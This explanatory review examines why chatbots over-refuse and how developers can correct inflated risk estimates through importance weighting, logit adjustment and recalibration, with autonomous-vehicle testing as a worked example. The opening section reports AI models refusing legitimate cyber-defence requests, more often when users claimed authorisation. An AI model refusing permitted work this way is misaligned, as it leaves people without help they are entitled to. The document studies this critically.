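Tests that use harmless prompts written to look dangerous can exaggerate how often models refuse real users' legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,390 single-turn conversations, all with legitimate requests, from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

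The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. This gap suggests that the words contribute to some refusals, but most refusals were of requests that contained none of them. Together with the overall refusal rate, these figures imply that only about 5% of the requests contained any of the terms. Those requests account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals, or 13%.

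The team's attempts to predict refusals also suggest that the models react more to a request's general resemblance to an attack than to particular words. A classifier that used only whether a request contained a listed term or a claim of authorisation had an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. One that used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, reached 0.827. Refused requests also clustered together, with refusals making up 33% of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12% for an answered one.

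Refusals also varied widely by task. The models refused 44% of requests to make systems more secure and 34% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none to analyse logs. A wrong base rate alone could explain some of this variation if log analysis seemed almost risk-free to begin with. It less easily explains why the models refused more often when students claimed authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed such statements from refused requests, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, though some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

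The refusal rates are probably overstated, because in a check of 200 responses the automatic detector counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. Since the conversations included no real attacks, they can't show whether a different threshold would have allowed the defenders' requests while still blocking attackers.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that a model's internal estimate of the user's intent predicts whether it refuses.

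### Whether models overstate how common dangers are

If a wrong base rate makes a chatbot refuse too often, the chatbot might also overestimate how common a danger is when someone asks. It may do so even before any safety training, because people write about plane crashes more than safe landings. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) credits Gordon and Van Durme (2013) with pointing out that language models can suffer from this *reporting bias*, the tendency of texts to mention unusual things more often than ordinary ones. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces the bias to the conversational rule that people don't usually state the obvious.

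Reporting bias amounts to oversampling that no developer chose. If people are 1,000 times more likely to write about a flight that crashes than about one that lands, the odds of a crash are 1,000 times too high in the text. But the text also contains accident statistics, and a model can learn from those instead. Liu and colleagues asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame some of the bias that earlier studies had seen in small ones. Naming typical colours is a much easier test than estimating how often rare disasters happen.

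Models trained only to predict text learn something about which events are likely. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five such models gave to paired sentences. In pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where one event is impossible, the models gave the possible event the higher probability 93% to 98% of the time. When the alternative was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they gave the likelier event the higher probability only 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better. The sentences were not about danger, and the probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are, so this is weak evidence about the risk estimates a current chatbot would give.

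Psychologists have described two habits that could distort stated risks. The *availability heuristic* is judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for it in which a model is asked for the probability of an outcome, then asked again after a recent example of that outcome is added, and the two answers are compared. The other habit is base-rate neglect, the fallacy that Axelsson described. Someone who neglects a base rate may know the correct figure but fail to use it, which is different from believing a wrong one. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue from theory rather than measurement that models are prone to both problems, partly because their training text need not reflect true frequencies.

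*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much misleading cues changed three models' probability judgements, and found average shifts of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Those averages combine base-rate neglect with other biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, so they don't show whether the models exaggerated danger. The benchmark's availability category actually tested whether the order of the options affected the answer.

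The most direct approach is to compare stated risks with real frequencies. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) did this using ten sources of US statistics, including rates of disease, drug use and arrests. A score of 100 meant a model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 meant they were no better than a crude guess, such as treating every answer as equally likely. The best model averaged 41. On a set of 63 harder questions about specific groups, a program that gave the overall average for every group would have scored 46. If 0 had been set at that program's performance instead of a crude guess, the models would have scored close to 0.

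These scores measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so they can't show whether models overstate danger. The method also works poorly for rare dangers, because models chose from ranges five percentage points wide and the researchers counted "0% to 5%" as 2.5%. If a risk were 1 in 1,000, a model that chose the correct range would appear to overstate it 25-fold.

In one experiment, researchers trained two models on 2,500 short stories about people sampled in realistic proportions from a national drug survey. When asked directly for probabilities, one model improved on 6 of 10 simple questions and the other on 3, and neither improved on any of 33 harder ones. Training on cases at their true frequency did not reliably teach the models to state that frequency. Training on too many harmful requests may likewise have little effect on the rates a model states.

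Researchers who checked the direction of the errors got mixed results. In the 2023 paper *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, a language model and 553 clinicians estimated the chance of disease before any test. The figures are medians, and the last reference value is calculated from the size of the reported errors.

| Disease | Reference value | Language model | Clinicians |
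|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms | about 0.5% | 26% | 20% |

The model overstated all three risks, but so did the clinicians, and they overstated two of them by more. The model may have learned to exaggerate from human writing, so the result doesn't show that safety training is the cause.

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The ratings followed recorded violent crime moderately well. But in Los Angeles, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents, even after the researchers controlled for crime and income. In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the crime rate were too closely correlated for the researchers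 to separate their effects.

The models' ratings show an error that varies by place and depends on the place's name, but a ten-point scale can't show whether the models overstate crime in general. When most of the models received map coordinates instead of names, their ratings barely varied, so hiding the names removed the accuracy along with the bias. A word like "exploit" poses the same problem for refusals, because it carries both some real information about risk and a misleading association.

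Some dangers have no observed frequency against which to check a model's estimate. One is existential risk from AI, for which *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an average answer of 10.2%, with newer models giving no higher estimates than older ones. When a frequency exists, researchers should ask models for numbers, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models and people attach different probabilities to the same words.

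Plečko and colleagues also came closest to measuring the effect of safety training, by testing several models before and after instruction tuning and human-feedback training. On the harder questions, the tuned versions did at least as well as the originals in every model family, though they did worse on some individual questions. This is mild evidence that tuning doesn't badly distort a model's picture of the world. But the tuning covered much more than refusal, and the scores again leave out the direction of the errors.

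### How much of over-refusal each explanation covers

Most over-refusal in finished chatbots probably happens because harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The Llama 2 chat models refused borderline requests hundreds of times more often than ordinary ones. A moderately wrong base rate could also produce that gap, but it would not explain why 248 well-chosen examples helped more than 22,000 ordinary ones, or why ordinary fine-tuning leaves harmful requests and lookalikes so hard to separate. "Misleading words" is too narrow a term for the problem, because most of the cyber-defenders who were refused had used none of the listed words.

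A wrong base rate explains the hurricane result and the behaviour of a model trained on refusals alone better than misleading words do. In a finished chatbot, it may also push requests that already look suspicious over the threshold for refusal. The earlier experiments on the amount of safety data can't separate the two causes, because adding harmful examples both raises the share of refusals and strengthens the association between certain topics and refusing. There is no sound basis yet for estimating what percentage of over-refusal comes from each cause.

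The missing experiment would vary only the share of harmful requests in the training data. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same number of examples, with harmful requests making up 0.1%, 1% or 10% of them. They would use the same set of harmful requests for every copy, repeating them as needed, so that the vocabulary stayed the same. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds of harm by 11, so if a wrong base rate causes over-refusal, the log-odds of refusal should rise by about 2.4 for every request, including the one about hurricanes. If misleading words are the cause, the log-odds should rise for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and hardly at all for the hurricane request.

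The researchers should also ask each copy what share of chatbot requests are harmful, and how many people per 100,000 suffer a burglary or a poisoning each year. The training may increase refusals without changing these answers. If the stated rates rise too, the model would also give exaggerated warnings to people who ask about medicines or travel.

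## Correcting during training with importance weights

A developer can train on far too many dangerous cases and still aim at the natural distribution by changing how much each case counts. The right amount is the *importance weight*, the natural probability of a case divided by its probability under the sampling used. Write $p(x)$ for the natural probability of a case $x$, $q(x)$ for its probability in the altered sample, and $f(x)$ for whatever the developer wants to average, such as a model's error. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

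$$E_p[f] = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = E_q[f\,w], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The average of $f$ in the natural world equals the average of the product $fw$ in the altered sample. This holds as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever $p(x)f(x)$ isn't zero, because weighting can't correct for cases that never appear in the sample.

The identity works best for estimating a single number about a finished system, such as a car's crash rate. Using it during training is harder, because the weights then affect what the model learns as well as how the developer adds up the results.

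### Estimating a crash rate from hard tests

American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 530,000 miles, which takes an average driver 38 years, according to Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. Ordinary traffic is therefore a very slow way to measure how often a driving system crashes. *Accelerated evaluation* uses deliberately hard tests instead and converts the result back to natural conditions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in four steps:

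1. Estimate the natural distribution $p(x)$ from driving data and choose a harder one, $q(x)$.
2. Draw test cases from $q(x)$.
3. Run the car in each test and record 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply each result by $p(x)/q(x)$ and take the average.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a car crashes when another vehicle cuts in front of it. The developer runs 1,000 tests, most of them with small gaps between the vehicles.

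| Gap | Natural share | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 98.9% | 10% | 9.89 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 400 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Very narrow | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1,000 | 104 | 0.3 |

The car crashed in 10.4% of the tests, but the weighted crash rate is 0.3 divided by 1,000, or 3 in 10,000 cut-ins. A thousand natural cut-ins would probably have included no crashes, and the developer would need about 107,000 to estimate the rate as precisely.

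In the ideal set of tests, every test would end in a crash, and the different kinds of crash would occur in the same proportions as on the road. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single test would be enough to find it. Building this set requires already knowing the crash rate, but a developer can get closer to it in steps. Zhao and colleagues simulated a batch of cut-ins, checked which ones led to crashes, made the next batch more like those, and repeated this.

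Their data came from sensor-equipped cars in ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The recordings contained 403,581 lane changes, and in about 174,000 of them the gap to the vehicle cutting in was shrinking. The researchers fitted curves to the gaps and closing speeds, then tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. The table shows how far the simulated car had to drive before the estimate was within 20% of the true value with 80% confidence.

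| Event | Natural driving | Hard tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came too close to the other vehicle | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 times |

Harder tests account for only part of this saving. For the first event, the researchers needed 364 hard cut-ins instead of about 5,900 natural ones, a 16-fold reduction. The rest came from not simulating the driving between cut-ins, which averaged 7.6 miles.

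Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method from single cut-ins to stretches of traffic with many vehicles. The surrounding vehicles make a decision at every time step, so the weight of a whole drive is a product:

$$w = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$, and $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do next. If the tests changed behaviour at every step, the product would vary enormously from one drive to another. Feng and colleagues therefore let the surrounding vehicles behave naturally almost all the time, which makes most of the ratios 1. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

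They trained this network by reinforcement learning to make the crash estimate as precise as possible. Following the idea behind Liu and Feng's theorem on rare events, they trained it only on critical moments. In the basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, they skipped 99.78% of the time steps.

The simulated car crashed in 0.32% of the hard tests, compared with about 1 in 6.3 million natural drives. After weighting, the crash rate estimated from the hard tests matched the rate from natural drives to within their margins of error. Reaching a 30% margin of error took an average of 91,000 hard tests instead of 190 million natural ones, or 2,100 times fewer.

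Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the hard tests, so the saving could have been larger. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. Uneven weights raised the number of tests needed roughly tenfold.

The check against natural traffic also had limited precision. At the natural crash rate, its 234 million drives would contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to rule out a large error in the overall rate but not a moderate one. The check is less precise for any single type of crash.

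The team then tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles from a simulator. The crash estimates reached the same 30% margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million natural tests for each. To make this practical, the researchers used a simplified model of the surrounding traffic, so the crash rates apply to that traffic and not to public roads.

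### How the estimate can fail

Weights correct for the choice of tests only if the natural probabilities are right. If very narrow cut-ins in the invented example make up 0.2% of natural cut-ins, but the weights assume 0.1%, the true crash rate is 5 in 10,000 and the estimate is still 3 in 10,000. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Errors of this kind are most likely for the dangerous situations that matter most, because recordings contain so few of them. Zhao and colleagues found two curves that fitted their data on the time left before a collision almost equally well, and chose the simpler one. Two such curves can nearly match for ordinary cut-ins but differ considerably for the most extreme ones. Comparing the hard tests with simulated natural traffic would not reveal the problem, since both rely on the same model of natural driving.

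A few large weights can also account for most of the estimate's uncertainty. The four crashes with narrow gaps do so in the example, although they contribute only a third of the estimated rate. One more crash with a narrow gap would raise the estimate by 8%, while one more with a very narrow gap would raise it by less than 1%.

The problem is worse when the developer is wrong about which situations are dangerous. Suppose a sensor fault also makes the car crash in 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins with a wide gap. The true crash rate is then about 13 in 10,000. But there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 wide-gap tests reveals the fault, which leaves the estimate at about 3 in 10,000. If one test reveals it, that crash has a weight of 9.89, and the estimate jumps to about 102 in 10,000. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, but any one of them is badly wrong.

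Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that the estimated crash rate may be too low when developers design tests around a stand-in model of the car. If the real car is unsafe in situations that the stand-in handles well, the tests will rarely include those situations. The researchers propose combining several stand-in models and adjusting the combination as results from the real car arrive.

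Feng and colleagues had a related problem. When their network learned only from traffic it controlled, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. If a network never produces a manoeuvre, it can't learn that the manoeuvre causes crashes. It may also learn to avoid crashes that would make the estimate less precise. The researchers solved this by collecting the training data under a fixed rule, with a 1% chance of a hostile manoeuvre at critical moments and natural behaviour otherwise.

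Tests that are efficient for measuring crashes can be inefficient for measuring needless braking, because crashes happen mainly in hard situations, while a car can brake needlessly in easy ones too. If the car in the example brakes needlessly in 1% of wide-gap cut-ins, it will do so about once in the 1,000 hard tests, compared with about ten times in 1,000 natural cut-ins. A developer therefore needs many ordinary scenes to tell whether a car is too cautious. Cao and colleagues evaluated an emergency safeguard by both its collision rate and how often it intervened, and converted their results from aggressive traffic back to natural driving.

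### Weighting the training loss

To use the identity in training, the developer lets $f(x)$ be the model's error on a case and multiplies each error by its weight. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 natural scenes contains a hazard, and that the training set has 1,000 hazards and 1,000 normal scenes. The weights are

$$w_{\text{hazard}} = \frac{0.001}{0.5} = 0.002, \qquad w_{\text{normal}} = \frac{0.999}{0.5} = 1.998$$

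The hazards now count as 2 examples in total and the normal scenes as 1,998. If the model's errors are equally large on both, hazards again make up 0.1% of the loss. Minimising this loss pushes the model's scores toward the natural probabilities, so in principle they don't need the odds correction. If the developer has the base rate wrong, though, the odds will be wrong by about the same factor. For example, assuming 1 hazard in 1,000 scenes when the truth is 1 in 10,000 makes the odds about ten times too high.

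Full weighting also removes the extra emphasis that was the reason for oversampling, but the model still sees a wider variety of hazards. A natural sample of 2,000 scenes would contain about two hazards, and the model would learn whatever those two happened to look like. In the weighted set, the same 0.1% of the loss comes from 1,000 different hazards. If the developer reached 1,000 by repeating a few hazards, this benefit disappears because the weights exactly cancel the repetition. Repetition then only makes the hazards' effect on training steadier, because they appear in more batches with less influence in each.

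A common measure of how much information uneven weights waste is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of the 2,000 weighted scenes is about 1,002. The hazards have so little weight that the full set estimates the average natural loss about as precisely as its 1,000 normal scenes would alone.

Weights can also correct for selecting scenes by difficulty, if the selection was recorded. In the earlier example of hard safe scenes, the 90 scenes with a visible object represent 999 natural scenes, so each needs a weight of 11.1. Each of the 10 scenes without one needs a weight of about 9,890. These weights restore the natural mix, but they reduce the effective sample size of the 100 safe scenes to about 10. If one of the scenes without an object is unusual, it still counts as nearly 10,000 scenes in training.

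### Partial weighting

A developer who wants some of the extra emphasis can raise the weights to a power β between 0 and 1. With β = 0 the weights have no effect, and with β = 1 they restore the natural mix. If the training set is half hazards and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, a model that learns the weighted mix perfectly will behave as follows:

| β | Hazards' share of the weighted examples | Odds too high by a factor of | Score when the true risk is 1% |
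|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 999 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 178 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 32 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 0.6% | 5.6 | 5.4% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1% |

Halfway between no weighting and full weighting, hazards still have about 30 times their natural share, and the scores overstate the odds of danger 32-fold. Partial weighting therefore gives up some emphasis on hazards for better calibration. The developer still has to correct the scores, but by less.

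*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* mentions 0.5 as a robust exponent in practice. Its weights have the opposite purpose, which is to raise the influence of classes that are still rare in the training set. But starting from the natural mix and weighting hazards up by the square root of 999 gives the same 3.1% as starting from an even mix and weighting them down by that amount.

*Prioritised experience replay*, which Schaul and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning in 2016, combines oversampling with this kind of weighting. The learning program stores its past experiences and trains on them again, replaying an experience more often if its prediction for that experience was far off. Weights then compensate, fully or partly, for the extra replays. Unlike keeping hazards at a fixed share of the training data, this method shifts its emphasis to other cases once the program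 predicts the earlier ones well.

### Waymo's experiments with reweighting

Bronstein and colleagues adapted this idea to their driving planner, in addition to the fixed and gradual sampling schedules described earlier. They kept the ten equal buckets of scenes sorted by difficulty. Every 1,000 training steps, they calculated the planner's average loss $L_i$ in each bucket and set the chance of sampling from bucket $i$ to

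$$q_i \propto e^{\gamma L_i}$$

The researchers also reserved a small probability for buckets the planner hadn't seen recently, so no bucket disappeared from training. A larger γ shifts more sampling to high-loss buckets. With γ = 0.1 the mix stayed close to natural, but with γ = 1 the hardest bucket soon supplied at least 75% of the scenes. Each bucket's natural share is 1/10, so its weight is $1/(10\,q_i)$, which they raised to the power β. The test used the same 20,000 randomly chosen segments of ordinary driving as before.

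| Sampling | β | Collision | Any failure | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the data | – | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Close to natural (γ = 0.1) | 0 | 1.32% | 2.99% | 81.9% |
| Close to natural (γ = 0.1) | 0.5 | 1.39% | 3.15% | 82.9% |
| Close to natural (γ = 0.1) | 1 | 1.63% | 3.28% | 80.3% |
| Mostly hard scenes (γ = 1) | 0 | 1.06% | 2.88% | 81.2% |
| Mostly hard scenes (γ = 1) | 0.5 | 1.47% | 3.36% | 82.6% |
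| Mostly hard scenes (γ = 1) | 1 | 1.99% | 3.93% | 82.3% |

At both settings, collisions rose as the weighting got stronger. With mostly hard scenes and no weights, the planner had the lowest collision rate of any planner Bronstein and colleagues tested. Half weighting removed nearly all of that benefit. In theory, full weighting should have returned the planner to the random tenth's collision rate of 1.50% of segments, but it collided in 1.99%, a difference too large to be chance.

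Bronstein and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, probably because uneven weights add noise. If the hardest bucket supplies 75% of the scenes and the other nine share the rest equally, the weights are 0.13 for scenes in the hardest bucket and 3.6 for the others. A batch of 100 scenes then estimates the average natural loss only about as precisely as 31 scenes sampled at their natural rates. Most of the computing time goes to hard scenes with little weight, and the planner learns ordinary driving from the remaining quarter.

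The unweighted planner also showed little sign of the harm that weights are meant to prevent. It covered 81.2% of the recorded distance, compared with 81.1% for the planner trained on the random tenth, so it was no more hesitant by this measure. Weighting might be more useful for a planner that learns from penalties instead of imitation, but this experiment didn't include one.

The researchers also tried nine versions of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which adds a second set of weights so that the planner does well even if the mix is less favourable than expected. The share of segments with any failure ranged from 2.83%, the best result in all their experiments, to 5.14%, the worst apart from the planner trained only on the easiest scenes. With so many settings and as few as four training runs for some, the best result may be partly luck. They concluded that adaptive sampling can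 match hand-tuned schedules. That seems fair, but judging by their own figures, the full correction is probably better left out.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Waymo's weights changed what the planner learned, but in the networks that Byrd and Lipton studied, the effect of weights faded during training. They trained some of these networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to how many test images a network classified as dogs.

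The 17 models trained with different importance weights also labelled individual images similarly, with 82% of them giving a test image the same label on average. The figure was about the same (78%) for networks with identical importance weights but different random starting points, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did. Mislabelling 5% of the training images didn't restore the weights' effect, because the networks memorised the wrong labels too.

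In one experiment, Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the images of one animal, and the networks then assigned more test images to the other animal. Weighting the loss to make up for the imbalance didn't correct this. Changing the mix of training data can therefore bias a large network in a way that importance weights don't undo.

The theory that followed explains why, starting with a simple linear classifier. Let $m$ be the *margin* of a training example, meaning the log-odds that the model gives to its correct label. When $m$ is large, the usual loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

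$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 999 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 999, or 6.9. This is large early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2. But if the model can classify every example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by increasing all its margins, and a fixed difference of 6.9 matters less as they grow. The dividing line between the classes ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and repeating or weighting an example doesn't change its position. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved this for weighted linear classifiers and, under further assumptions, for networks with several layers.

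Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the fault lies with the loss and not with the size of the network. They proposed a loss that shrinks more slowly for large margins, roughly as $1/m^{\alpha}$. A weight then gives

$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\left(m/w^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

so it divides the margin instead of subtracting from it. The effect stays in proportion however large the margins become. In experiments with imbalanced photographs, this loss with weights was up to 9% more accurate than the usual loss with weights.

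However, the remedy doesn't restore the identity. Under the theory of Wang and colleagues, one version of the loss needs weights equal to the cube of the imbalance, so a class that is 10 times too rare gets a weight of 1,000 instead of 10. They also judged success by accuracy on test data with a different mix. A better-placed dividing line doesn't make the model's probabilities match the natural base rate, so a developer who needs probabilities would still have to check them.

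Stopping training early is a simpler way to keep the effect of the weights, but the strength of that effect then depends on when training stops. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, networks trained with different weights converged after about 230 passes through the cat and dog photographs. Penalising large parameters preserved some of the effect when the training classes were equally common but made no difference when they were not, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to correct an uneven mix.

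The 2026 paper *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* shows that weights can help a network learn rare classes earlier in training. In its experiment, a small network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, to separate common from rare digits by step 150, and to tell the rare digits apart by step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In the paper's simplified model, however, the weights don't change the solution the network eventually reaches.

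This is a problem for full weighting in a network that trains until it fits all its training data. Reducing the weight of hazards to their natural share slows learning about them, which oversampling was meant to prevent. By the end of training, the correction to the base rate may also have faded.

Some large networks don't reach that point. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise sentences with the same meaning, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune this model for only three or four passes. Weights probably still matter in such short training runs, and in any task where a large network can't fit all the training examples.

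### Logit adjustment

A classifier can also take account of the changed mix without giving hazards less weight. *Logit adjustment* adds a constant to the model's log-odds during training and removes it afterwards. Write $f(x)$ for the log-odds that the network produces, π for the natural base rate, π′ for the share of hazards in the training set, and σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability. During training, the predicted probability is

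$$s(x) = \sigma\bigl(f(x)+\delta\bigr), \qquad \delta = \ln\left[\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right]$$

After training, the developer drops δ and takes $\sigma(f(x))$ as the risk. With an even mix and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, δ is 6.9. For a scene with a true risk of 1%, a network that has learned the mix perfectly produces log-odds of −4.6. Adding δ, as in training, gives a risk of 91%, which is correct for the even mix. Leaving it out gives the true risk of 1%. With more than two classes, the developer adds $\ln(\pi'_y/\pi_y)$ to the score for each class $y$ during training.

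Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment in 2020 for the opposite purpose, to help rare classes when the training data are imbalanced, but the arithmetic is the same. Unlike weighting, logit adjustment keeps each hazard's full influence on the loss, so the developer can get natural probabilities without giving up the extra emphasis.

Like King and Zeng's corrected intercept, it assumes the model is flexible enough to fit the truth. Weighting is therefore the better choice for a model as simple as the one in Fithian and Hastie's oatmeal example.

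For most networks, logit adjustment also differs little from subtracting δ from the finished model's log-odds, because the network's own constant term can absorb the change. Logit adjustment is more useful when the correction varies from case to case. For the hard safe scenes above, δ would be 2.4 for scenes with a visible object and 9.2 for scenes without one, and no scene would need a weight of 9,890.

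Wang and colleagues point out that logit adjustment, which adds a constant to the log-odds, is much like weighting the usual loss, so it also stops working without early stopping or a penalty on large parameters. It also doesn't help with a planner that outputs only a path, so its developer has to choose between weights and a milder training mix.

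## Correcting the scores after training and testing at the real frequency

A developer who trained a model on too many dangerous cases can often correct its probabilities without retraining it. The right method depends on how they built the training mix and what they know about the base rate.

If developers changed only how common each class was and they know the base rate, they should start with the odds formula, which needs no further data. If they synthesised cases or picked them by difficulty, the formula no longer holds, and they need to fit a correction on labelled cases in natural proportions. If the base rate is unknown or keeps changing, they can estimate it from unlabelled cases and then apply the formula. They always have to test the result at the real frequency of danger, which takes far more cases than most test sets contain.

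### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

*Recalibration* means learning a rule that turns a finished model's scores into probabilities. The most common rule is *Platt scaling*, which John Platt designed in 1999 for support vector machines. It is a logistic regression with a single input, the model's own score:

1. Set aside labelled cases in their natural proportions that played no part in the training.
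2. Run the finished model on them and convert each score $s$ to log-odds, $z=\ln(s/(1-s))$.
3. Find the values of $a$ and $b$ that make these probabilities fit the outcomes best:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}}$$

4. Apply the same $a$ and $b$ to every new score.

Suppose the fit gives $a=-5$ and $b=0.8$. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, which the correction lowers to −3.2, or a probability of 3.8%. A score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 21%.

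The odds formula is a special case, with $b$ fixed at 1 and $a$ calculated from the two base rates. For an even training mix and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, $a$ is −6.9. Platt scaling learns $a$ from the data instead, so the developer doesn't need to know the base rate. It also adjusts $b$, which corrects scores that are too extreme. Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, $a$, so their scores stayed too extreme.

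Many developers skip step 2 and use the raw score $s$, as Platt did. Phelps and colleagues proved that using $s$ cannot correct a model that has learned an undersampled mix perfectly, because the true log-odds are then linear in $z$, not in $s$. In their simulations of an event with a base rate of 0.22%, using $s$ severely underestimated the risk for the cases most likely to be positive. It does work for a model whose scores cluster around 0.5 in a particular way, and random forests come close to that pattern.

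*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a straight line. It requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The procedure sorts the labelled cases by score and starts by giving each one its own outcome, 1 for danger and 0 for none. Wherever a value is higher than the next one up, it merges the two and gives both their average, and it continues until the values never fall. For example, take six cases with these outcomes, from the lowest score to the highest:

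| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| After two merges | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The result is a step function, which can correct any distortion that preserves the ranking. But the top step here is based on a single case, so every future case with a score that high would get a probability of 100%. Cases on the same step also get the same probability, and these ties can change the AUROC slightly.

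According to *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, isotonic regression does at least as well as Platt scaling when there are more than about 1,000 cases. For rare dangers, the number of events is a better guide than the number of cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a thousand cases drawn at the real frequency will probably contain no events, in which case neither method can learn anything from them.

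Phelps and colleagues also tried these methods in the simulations that showed the odds formula's weakness with imperfect models. The table shows the average error in percentage points for an event with a base rate of 2.1%, after fitting each correction on 100,000 natural cases. The flexible version of Platt scaling uses a smooth curve instead of a straight line.

| Correction | Model perfect on its training mix | Scores too close to 0.5 | Scores too close to 0 or 1 |
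|---|---|---|---|
| Odds formula | 0 | 0.75 | 2.39 |
| Platt scaling, raw scores | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Platt scaling, log-odds | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Platt scaling, log-odds, flexible | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds, is never far from the best method. The flexible version handles extreme scores better but needs more events. At a base rate of 0.22%, 100,000 cases held only about 220 events, and the flexible version's error for the perfect model was three times that of the straight line.

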